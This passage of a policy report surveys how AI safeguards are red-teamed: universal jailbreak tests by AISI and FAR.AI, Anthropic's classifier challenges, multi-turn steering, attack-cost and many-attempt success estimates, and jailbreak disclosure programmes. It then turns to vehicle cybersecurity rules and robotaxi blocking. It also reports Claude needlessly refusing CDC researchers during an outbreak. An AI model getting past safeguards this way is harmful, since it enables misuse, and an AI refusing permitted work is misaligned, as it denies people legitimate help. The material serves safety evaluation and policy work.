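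Most of these tests look for a universal jailbreak, but the definition varies. Anthropic has required detailed answers to every question on a short list, while Timm and colleagues required success on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, criticises the lack of an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

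OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds a harder requirement for hacking, which is that a jailbreak must keep working through a long task. A serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so a jailbreak that works once may be of little use. If it gets past the safeguards on 95% of turns, and a single block ends the task, the chance of completing 100 turns is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. OpenAI therefore tests candidate jailbreaks on CyberGym, a set of long hacking tasks, which also shows whether a jailbreak makes the model less capable. The best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search barely reduced capability. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

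The last step is to repair the safeguards and test again. With the same jailbreak, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the original safeguards and none after OpenAI repaired them. Variations on the jailbreak might still work. The retest doesn't always happen. AISI broke the cyber safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, in six hours, but according to The Decoder it couldn't verify the final repair because of a configuration problem.

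### AISI against GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, in July 2026. Four private red-teaming organisations had started attacking it on 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the launch. AISI attacked the model in rounds, reporting jailbreaks and trying again after OpenAI changed the safeguards.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model appeared to keep its full hacking ability. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

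This account comes from the developer, which had no reason to make its own safeguards look worse than they were. However, the system card doesn't give the number of testers or their total hours. AISI could also see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. A criminal whose request fails has to guess which safeguard blocked it and why, and would probably need much longer.

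A criminal also risks losing their account. When a user repeatedly tries to chain exploits together, OpenAI can escalate the account for review and then restrict or ban it. A determined attacker can open new accounts, but each ban slows the attacker down and may destroy a half-finished task.

OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol and that the company retested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The overview mentions external testing but doesn't say how long any outside team needed to break Astra, so there is no figure to compare with the hours AISI spent on Sol.

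### Anthropic's prize challenges

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two contests in which people attacked a model guarded by safety classifiers, which the company had trained on synthetic examples of allowed and forbidden content. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Nobody won the prize of up to $15,000. The prototype they attacked also refused too many harmless questions, which makes the result less impressive, because a model can block every jailbreak by refusing everything.

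The second contest, in February 2025, was a public demo in which entrants tried to get a chatbot to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, over 300,000 chat interactions and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did over the next two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. A five-day demo would have missed both. Anthropic had also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted better attackers or persuaded people to keep going.

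The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal could only find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have updated them and investigated users who kept triggering them. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, though most users ran it again.

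The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that the first contest counted only universal jailbreaks, since a partial jailbreak, which works on only some of the questions, would also reveal a worrying gap. The public demo supports his objection. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so partial jailbreaks were evidently common. Anthropic also gives 339 as the total number of participants, so it probably counted only people who got at least one answer. A partial jailbreak may be of little use to someone trying to build a weapon from scratch, who needs many correct answers, but a trained chemist may be missing only one.

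Anthropic also ran an automated test of an improved version of the classifiers, using 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for users' ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

### Four models attacked with one toolkit

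Contests and private tests each cover one developer's model, so they give little basis for judging which model is safest. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI attacked four leading models under nearly identical conditions. It collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums, and wrote software to combine them. One set had 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

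Running all 1,500 combinations on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues filtered them. A combination first had to succeed on four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the domain's full set of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
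|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Expert attacks did well in the same domains as random attacks, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively.

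The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's results, because OpenAI had by then blocked the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, and FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. It left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's replies, which tend to work better on well-defended models but cost more to run. In February 2026, AISI had announced one such method, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's zeros are therefore evidence that the two models resist cheap, widely known attacks, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that they don't certify a model as secure.

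The $58 is FAR.AI's total spending on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to check that it works reliably, which can cost more than the average. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's average was $24, but it estimated that an attacker would spend $206 to get a first confirmed jailbreak. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

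The graders' errors also make the 75% bar stricter than it looks. If a jailbreak works on 90% of requests but the graders miss 23.6% of the breaks, its measured success rate is only about 69%, and it fails. At the average error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to pass. In biology the graders missed a third of the real breaks in the sample, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67%. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can't be the whole explanation, because the expert's combinations did produce ten against the older Grok 4.3. The misses must therefore be less common for some jailbreaks than for others.

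The ranking is much more reliable. FAR.AI's staff read 200 randomly chosen answers from two earlier models by Anthropic and OpenAI and found no real breaks, so the graders were not missing a large number of them.

A test with a lower bar for success produced very different results. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that researchers at Cisco got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. Eliciting some information about biological weapons is much easier than getting detailed answers to three quarters of a list of technical requests. Steering a conversation also lets the attacker adapt to the chatbot's replies, which FAR.AI's fixed prompts did not allow.

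### Has it become harder to break safeguards?

The best-defended models have become harder to jailbreak. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations, though every system it tested still had some weakness. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI red-teamed GPT-5 for OpenAI and found the model's safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse stronger than those of the earlier o3.

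Safeguards have probably improved more than the increase in hours suggests, because attackers have become better too. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads AISI's safeguards red team, describes breaking every leading model the team tested, but with increasingly sophisticated attacks.

Davies credits this progress to dedicated engineering. It doesn't come automatically with greater capability, which Davies finds is only weakly correlated with resistance to jailbreaks and accounts for about a tenth of the variation (*R*² = 0.097). FAR.AI's results fit this finding. Grok 4.5 is newer than Grok 4.3 and no longer has the older model's weakness in biology, but random search found more universal jailbreaks in it overall.

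It is less clear that the effort needed to break safeguards kept rising during 2026. AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, but we can't infer a trend from these times because the system card doesn't give exact figures and AISI's access may have differed. Anthropic's 3,700 hours are even less comparable. Most of those hours were spent by people who failed, and a few specialists who can watch the classifiers at work should be far faster than a crowd that can't.

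Developers could make the trend much easier to follow by giving AISI the same access to each new model. The results would be comparable if AISI also used the same standard for a successful attack each time and published the number of testers and the hours until the first universal jailbreak. Testing by a second team with ordinary customer access would show how much the inside information helps.

### Success over many attempts

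An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each jailbreak attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 3,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Participants in the public demo averaged nearly 900 chat interactions each, so four such people could make 3,000 attempts in a week, and a program could make them in an afternoon. Astra's refusal rate was 91.5%. With the remaining 8.5% failure rate, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, though OpenAI's other safeguards might still block the answer.

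Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose an attacker has 30 ideas and tries each in 100 slightly different wordings. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, and one idea in 1,000 works, the average success rate is still 0.1% per attempt. But the attacker has made only 30 independent attempts, so the chance of at least one success is about 3%, compared with 95% if all 3,000 were independent.

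Timm and colleagues correct for this when they estimate costs. They measure how similar two jailbreaks are by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either. They then calculate an effective number of jailbreaks,

*N* = (Σᵢ *w*ᵢ)² / Σᵢⱼ *w*ᵢ *w*ⱼ *ρ*ᵢⱼ,

where *ρ*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of jailbreaks *i* and *j*, and *w*ᵢ is the chance that jailbreak *i* passes both screening and confirmation. Ten equally good jailbreaks with nothing in common count as ten, and ten identical ones count as one. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the ten count as 100/55, or about 1.8. The estimated cost of finding one is then 5.5 times higher than if all ten were distinct. The correction is debatable, because someone drawing at random from FAR.AI's own pool would find one of the ten just as quickly either way. It makes more sense for attackers who have to come up with their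 own ideas and may never think of the one that works.

Attackers become more likely to succeed as they learn. In Anthropic's demo, participants improved with practice and feedback, and all the successes came at the end. Anyone who assumed a constant success rate and estimated it from the first five days would have put it at zero.

Defenders can also keep attempts from being independent. If a company bans an account after 50 blocked attempts, an attacker whose attempts each have a 0.1% chance of success has about a 5% chance of succeeding before the ban, and would need 60 accounts to make 3,000 attempts. If the company also repairs the weakness after the first success, the attacker may have to start again. A test that measures only the model's replies leaves out both effects.

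### The resilience gap and the limits of automated benchmarks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has proposed a standard way to measure how much attacks weaken a model. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the measure the resilience gap. A model first answers a standard set of hazardous prompts and gets a safety score *S*(normal). It then faces the same kind of test with common jailbreak techniques applied, which gives *S*(attacked). The gap is

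*S*(normal) − *S*(attacked).

In the first version of the benchmark, 0.5, the average score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of them received a lower safety grade. Five models that also accept images lost an average of 25.27 percentage points. No human red team could compare so many models under the same conditions. Developers can also repeat the test after every change.

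The gap can mislead if it appears without the two scores behind it. A model whose score falls from 99% to 80% under attack has a gap of 19 points, and one that falls from 65% to 60% has a gap of 5, but the first is safer both with and without an attack. A model that refuses every question has no gap.

MLCommons uses the same automated evaluator for both scores to make the comparison fair. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator is equally accurate on both sets of answers, and a jailbreak that disguises the question may also disguise the answer. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful normally and 25% are harmful under attack, a real gap of 20 points. If the evaluator detects 90% of the harmful answers normally but only 70% under attack, the measured rates are 4.5% and 17.5%, a gap of 13 points. MLCommons planned a more accurate evaluator and a wider range of attacks for version 1.0,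 scheduled for early 2026.

Benchmarks that count only harmful answers also miss needless refusals. Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Constantin, and such a benchmark would count this as a success. A leaderboard from Scale Labs therefore scores models on both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. It also keeps some of its prompts private, because developers might otherwise train on them, deliberately or not.

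Keeping a benchmark's prompts private doesn't solve the larger problem, which is that its attacks stay the same, while a human red team tries something else when an attack fails. A good score is therefore better evidence that a developer has handled known attacks than that the model can withstand an expert attacker.

### Where to report a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak independently may have nobody to report it to, unlike a tester under contract, who reports to whoever commissioned the test. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI criticised how developers receive such reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed a universal jailbreak to the model safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI. The email included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated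 reply.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. People who find jailbreaks may also hesitate to report them because probing for harmful answers breaks the developers' terms of use, and the legal protection companies promise security researchers may not cover it.

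Google argues that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which it thinks disclosure programmes don't suit. It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Recent cases give each side some support. Individual repairs can be quick, as when Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique within weeks and OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks AISI reported. But AISI expected to find similar ones again, which suggests that the underlying weakness takes longer to fix.

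Even if Google is right about repairs, its reporting tools are a poor way for it to learn about a serious jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't explain the method that produced it. Google warns on a separate form for reporting unlawful content that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. These tools may well help Google count bad answers across millions of users.

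### Confidentiality and who grades the report

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose any jailbreak without the company's consent, even one it has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

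There is a good case for keeping a jailbreak secret while it still works. Anyone who reads about it could use it, and a weapon made with its help would do much more harm than a delay in publication. The danger may also continue after one company fixes the flaw, if the same technique works on other companies' models.

That last possibility is also a reason to change the agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a researcher who signs one may not be clearly allowed to warn the other companies or a government. They propose that agreements keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but allow a general account after a repair or a fixed period, with exceptions for governments and other affected developers. This seems better than permanent silence, though a general account can still give a skilled reader a useful hint.

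Strict terms may also drive away people who find flaws. Some commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, and one wrote that it was a lot to ask. Those who won't sign can keep quiet, publish the jailbreak or sell it. Forum comments don't show how many good researchers stay out.

Anthropic set up a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks after the government's intervention over Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why the rules are looser for cyber jailbreaks than for weapons. The rules may also differ because software owners can patch a vulnerability once they know about it, while nobody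 can withdraw the instructions for a chemical weapon.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria. Anthropic's draft severity scale is public, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published criteria for every kind of serious harm and an appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and public statistics would include these cases.

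The companies may leave some reports unanswered for legal reasons. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a risk could later help someone who sues a developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as a possible explanation, but they also mention understaffed or disorganised safety teams. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

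In the longer term, Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearing house to receive jailbreak reports year-round. It would check who the finder is, grade the jailbreak by a shared standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. Developers would get a limited period to repair their safeguards before the finder could publish. Participating companies would fund a reward, and the clearing house would publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

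The model for this is CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It passes a report to the affected companies, helps arrange repairs and a period of secrecy, and then publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part, and they don't cite a jailbreak that anyone has repaired through it. CERT/CC's long record suggests that the process works for software, but FLARE-AI hasn't yet shown that it works for chatbots.

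Jailbreaks would be harder for the clearing house to handle than software flaws. A coordinator can usually check that a patch closes a particular hole, but a repaired classifier may block the reported prompt and still let through a close variation, so the clearing house would need its own red team to attack each model again after the repair. Grading a report about a biological weapon also takes experts who can tell whether the chatbot's answer is correct. Thieves would want a central store of working jailbreaks against every major model, so the clearing house would have to protect it well and delete what it no longer needed.

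FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, which examined the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, notes that developers can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on one can keep working indefinitely. Reporting the jailbreak can still help the developer improve the next version. Publishing it after a fixed period, as is done with software flaws, would mostly help attackers, because the existing copies would remain unpatched.

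## Rules for approving self-driving cars and what they ask about deliberate interference

Chatbot developers can mostly choose which outsiders test their models, but carmakers can't sell a new model in Europe until a government approval authority has examined it. UN Regulation 155 (R155) made cybersecurity part of that examination. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car security company VicOne, R155 has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. It requires carmakers to plan mainly for attackers who break into a vehicle's electronics.

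### The audit and the approval under Regulation 155

The current text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN commission UNECE, requires separate checks on the company and the vehicle. The company must show that it has a cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding and treating risks. The system must cover each vehicle type from development through production and until the last vehicle of that type is off the road. Auditors look at how the company identifies threats, tests its vehicles, watches for new attacks and keeps its risk assessment current. If they are satisfied, the authority issues a certificate that lasts at most three years.

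With that certificate, the company can apply for approval of a vehicle type. It has to submit an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it found, and test whether the protections work. The authority checks the documents and then tests a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) uses separate application forms and reports for the audit and the vehicle check.

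The authority tests only a sample of the protections, focusing on the risks that the assessment rates as high. The manufacturer writes that assessment, so the manufacturer strongly influences what the authority tests. For example, if the manufacturer lists 200 risks and rates 20 as high, the authority might test 15 of those and five of the other 180. A risk that the manufacturer rated too low would then have about a 3% chance of being tested, and a risk it left out would have almost none.

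Other countries provide some protection against a lenient authority. Before granting its first approval, each authority must upload its methods and minimum performance levels to a shared database, where other authorities have 14 days to comment. After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. If the authority finds the reports or the manufacturer's response inadequate, it can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate. The public sees very little of this, because R155 doesn't require anyone to publish the risk assessment or the test results.

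### Whether the annex covers signs, sensors and people

An annex to R155 lists 30 numbered threats, with examples, that every risk assessment must consider. Most are threats to computers and communications, such as a bribed employee with access to the company's servers or a virus on a USB stick. The table compares the annex with four kinds of interference.

| Interference | Nearest entry in the annex | Fit |
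|---|---|---|
| Fake satellite navigation signals | Spoofed messages, with satellite navigation as an example | Clearly covered |
| Laser pulses aimed at a lidar | Interference with sensors; manipulation of what a sensor measures | Probably covered |
| An altered sign or a printed instruction | Accepting information from an untrusted source | Doubtful |
| A person or a cone in front of the car | None | Not covered by name |

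It isn't certain that the listed threats include lidar attacks. One entry reads "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which could mean any sensor or only wireless ones. Another covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The remedies listed for these entries are controls on remote access and measures against unauthorised access, which would not stop a roadside laser. Comparing data from different sources would be more useful, but that remedy is listed under a threat about falsified mileage and driving data.

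An altered sign fits R155 less well. The annex lists information from an untrusted source under communication channels and prescribes a check that messages are authentic. A camera filming a sign does take in such information, but the sign has no digital signature to check. Obstruction by a person hardly fits, since R155 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Someone who blocks a robotaxi attacks no component, although the result is close to "vehicle functions stop working", which the annex lists among the possible effects of an attack.

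R155 also requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk" beyond those on the list. Researchers have prevented a commercially available car from detecting a stop sign by putting stickers on the sign. Once such a result is public, a manufacturer whose cars use similar software would have trouble defending an assessment that ignores it. Under the present text, an authority could reasonably ask about altered signs, but it could also reasonably treat them as a matter for safety engineers.

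Adding altered signs to the annex would settle the question, and amendments are possible. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records one, passed by 35 votes to none, that improved the examples of spoofing. Adding obstruction would make less sense, because the people who review encryption keys and software updates have no particular expertise in judging how long a frightened passenger should have to wait.

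### The new UN rules on automated driving

Obstruction fits more naturally into rules about how a car drives. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes two versions with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The other version, a global technical regulation, is for countries that write the requirements into their own law, including those where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

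UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force within about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. A United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026) gives the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Meanwhile, the EU has its own regulation for fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex), which also requires a safety management system and evidence that the car is free of unreasonable risk.

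Under the new UN rules, a manufacturer must pass an audit of its safety management and submit a safety case. The evidence comes from simulation, closed tracks and public roads, and the authority also assesses whether the simulations are credible. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report on them, and each vehicle must carry a data recorder. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the rules set no single performance figure.

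This approach has an advantage against deliberate interference, because an attacker can easily avoid doing whatever a fixed test contains. But a manufacturer may leave blocking out of its safety case, and the authority may not notice. Authorities can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's evidence. However, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's (2026) comments to the US government, the January 2026 draft made these tests optional and didn't precisely define their scenarios.

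The draft's safe fallback also works badly for a car under attack. A car that can't continue has to reach a "mitigated risk condition", which normally means a controlled stop. Stopping is a good response to a broken sensor, but people who surround a robotaxi want it to stop, and the passengers may be in more danger the longer it stays there. In October 2026 Britain submitted a list of open questions about this condition, including what a company must do afterwards. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists a British paper on possible requirements for a car that doesn't get the remote support it expects, and a European Commission proposal that companies prepare a recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet. All of these are proposals for the next phase of work, which the group plans to continue into 2028.

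The reporting rules have a similar gap. According to the Alliance, the January draft's thresholds for a reportable event included an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The attack on Doug Fulop's Waymo in San Francisco would have met neither threshold. The rules also provide for periodic reports on broader trends, and a company that counted cases of people blocking its cars could include them there.

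### Foreseeable misuse

Safety rules have long required manufacturers to expect some misuse, usually by the person in the driver's seat. In slides on principles for driver-assistance rules, Bocharov (2021) wrote that a driver-assistance system "must prevent reasonably foreseeable risks of driver misuse or abuse". UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) now governs approval of these systems, in which the human remains responsible for driving.

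The word "foreseeable" applies more widely in the rules for automated driving. AUTOCRYPT summarises the goal as preventing deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If a car may hand control back to a human, the draft requires it to keep checking that this person is awake and correctly seated. The safety case must also cover reasonably foreseeable situations on the road. After the incidents in Denver and San Francisco, no robotaxi company could credibly call a person blocking its car unforeseeable. The draft gives no guidance on how many situations the safety case must cover, which the Alliance says leaves manufacturers with an "infinite test space".

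The United States has the best-known case of a regulator holding a manufacturer responsible for misuse. In April 2024 the road safety regulator NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It had examined 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that Tesla's measures to keep drivers engaged were too weak for what Autopilot let them do, and that drivers expected more of the system than it could deliver. Tesla had recalled about two million cars the previous December to add stronger warnings and checks, and NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall was enough.

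NHTSA's finding is relevant to attackers because the agency looked beyond the driver's fault to the product's design. If a company can predict how people will misuse a product and could cheaply reduce the harm, its design is part of the problem. But Tesla controls what its drivers see and can switch a feature off for those who ignore warnings, while Waymo has no such control over a hostile stranger who puts a traffic cone on a car. The finding therefore supports a duty to protect passengers when someone blocks a car much more strongly than a duty to prevent every blocking.

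### Great Britain

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise self-driving vehicles and license the companies that operate them without a human in charge. Under its safety principles, authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it makes it a crime to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold safety information from them. It also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents in order to learn from them, not to assign blame. In 2025 the government planned to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

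Prosecutors wouldn't need a special law for most interference with a self-driving car. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to put something on a road, or interfere with a vehicle or traffic sign, where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Putting a sticker on a stop sign to hide it from cars fits that description well. The Act also prohibits climbing onto a vehicle or tampering with its mechanism without good reason. Placing a cone on a stationary car may not be obviously dangerous, but anyone who deliberately blocks a road can be prosecuted for obstructing the highway.

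Denver prosecutors at first found no damage in the egg-throwing case. An English prosecutor with the same evidence could have started with the blocked road, because obstruction doesn't require damage. British police might still not give such cases much priority, and a criminal charge comes too late to help the passengers. Approval rules can require the company to prepare for an attack whether or not anybody catches the attacker.

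### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in when it suspects a defect. The United States takes part in the global version of the new UN rules. But NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries are only expected to begin a process for adopting some or all of those rules, and that a country that decides not to adopt them gives its reasons in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and dealings with emergency services. It is taking comments until July 2027, so binding federal rules based on that work are probably years away.

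Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew this reporting for three years with "streamlined" requirements, to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, wants the reports to include whether the car used remote assistance, whether it went into its safe fallback, and how many miles the fleet drove. The mileage would make it possible to calculate a rate. The first two items would also help with deliberate interference, but only if cases where a car was blocked without a crash had to be reported. The organisation's list does not include the cause of a stop.

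California is stricter than the federal government because it requires companies to get state permits before they can run driverless cars and carry passengers in them. Companies must also report collisions to the state's motor vehicle department and have a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with their cars. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The law also requires each car to have a two-way voice link for emergency responders, and it gives companies two minutes to direct their fleets out of an area after officials order them to. Such an order could keep more robotaxis away from a hostile crowd, but it can't free a car that people have already surrounded.

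In 2025 the department proposed that companies also report vehicles that become immobilised. These reports would be the most relevant kind of data on deliberate interference because they would include cars that stopped without a collision. To make the reports useful for studying interference, companies would also have to record whether a software fault or a person in the way stopped the car.

### Three standards and the gap between them

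R155 doesn't prescribe a method for finding threats, and many companies use ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity engineering. Developers list what needs protecting and work out how an attacker could reach it. They then rate each attack's potential harm to safety, finances, operations or privacy, and its feasibility, which depends on factors such as the time, skill and equipment an attacker needs. Blocking a car with one's body would get the highest feasibility rating, but developers may never rate it because the standard covers the security of electrical and electronic systems.

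ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise in a car when nothing has broken. Its sensors may miss a pedestrian in low sun, for example, or the driver may misunderstand what the system can do. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the known ones, and keep searching for unknown ones. The standard includes foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate abuse of a feature, and it leaves security attacks to ISO/SAE 21434.

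UL 4600, an American standard whose drafting was led by the engineer Philip Koopman, covers the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists many hazards and weaknesses that the developer must address or give a reason for leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment of the safety case. It sets no pass mark and requires no particular technology. It also asks for measurements that would reveal, after launch, whether an assumption in the safety case was wrong. The lists include the behaviour of people around the vehicle, so UL 4600 addresses hostile pedestrians more clearly than either ISO standard does.

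The division between the two ISO standards is awkward for altered signs. If rain and graffiti make a stop sign unreadable to a car, the problem falls under ISO 21448. If someone makes the same marks on purpose, it looks like an attack, but ISO/SAE 21434 applies poorly because the attacker has not touched any electronics. The camera receives the same image in both cases, so the sign can go untested if the security team treats it as a perception problem and the safety team treats it as an attack.

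The simplest solution is for the safety team to test the condition regardless of its cause, and for the security team to advise on how much worse a deliberate version could be. That advice matters because an attacker can choose the worst pattern and junction, whereas graffiti appears at random. Newer guidance for highly automated vehicles, distributed by the standards body BSI, covers safety from design to deployment and outlines cybersecurity considerations, so the two teams could at least work from one document.

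### One audit question: a robotaxi boxed in with passengers inside

An auditor might ask for evidence that a robotaxi copes when a person boxes it in while passengers are inside. Coping could reasonably mean that the company quickly notices someone is blocking the car, a worker speaks to the passengers, police get an accurate location, and the car leaves when it can do so without endangering anyone, including the attacker.

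The company and the auditor would agree on limits in advance, such as a worker speaking to the passengers within 30 seconds in at least 95% of cases. If the auditor stages 59 blockings and workers respond within 30 seconds every time, the result supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that they do so in at least 95% of cases. The remote staff shouldn't know when the tests are coming, because people answer faster when they expect a call. Some tests should trap several cars at once during a busy hour, to see whether requests pile up as they did in the San Francisco power cut.

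Records from real trips are the other half of the evidence, and the auditor has to check them for incidents the company failed to count. Suppose a fleet had 10,000 stops of more than two minutes last year and the company labelled 40 of them as deliberate blockings. If the auditor watches videos of 300 randomly chosen stops from the other 9,960 and finds no blockings, the 95% upper limit is still about 1% of those stops, or roughly 100 missed blockings, more than twice as many as the company reported. To lower the limit to about ten, the auditor would have to watch about 3,000 videos. Software could pick out stops with a person close to the car, but the auditor would still need to check a sample of the rest.

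How much of this evidence an authority would request depends on the regime.

| Regime | What an authority could ask for | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
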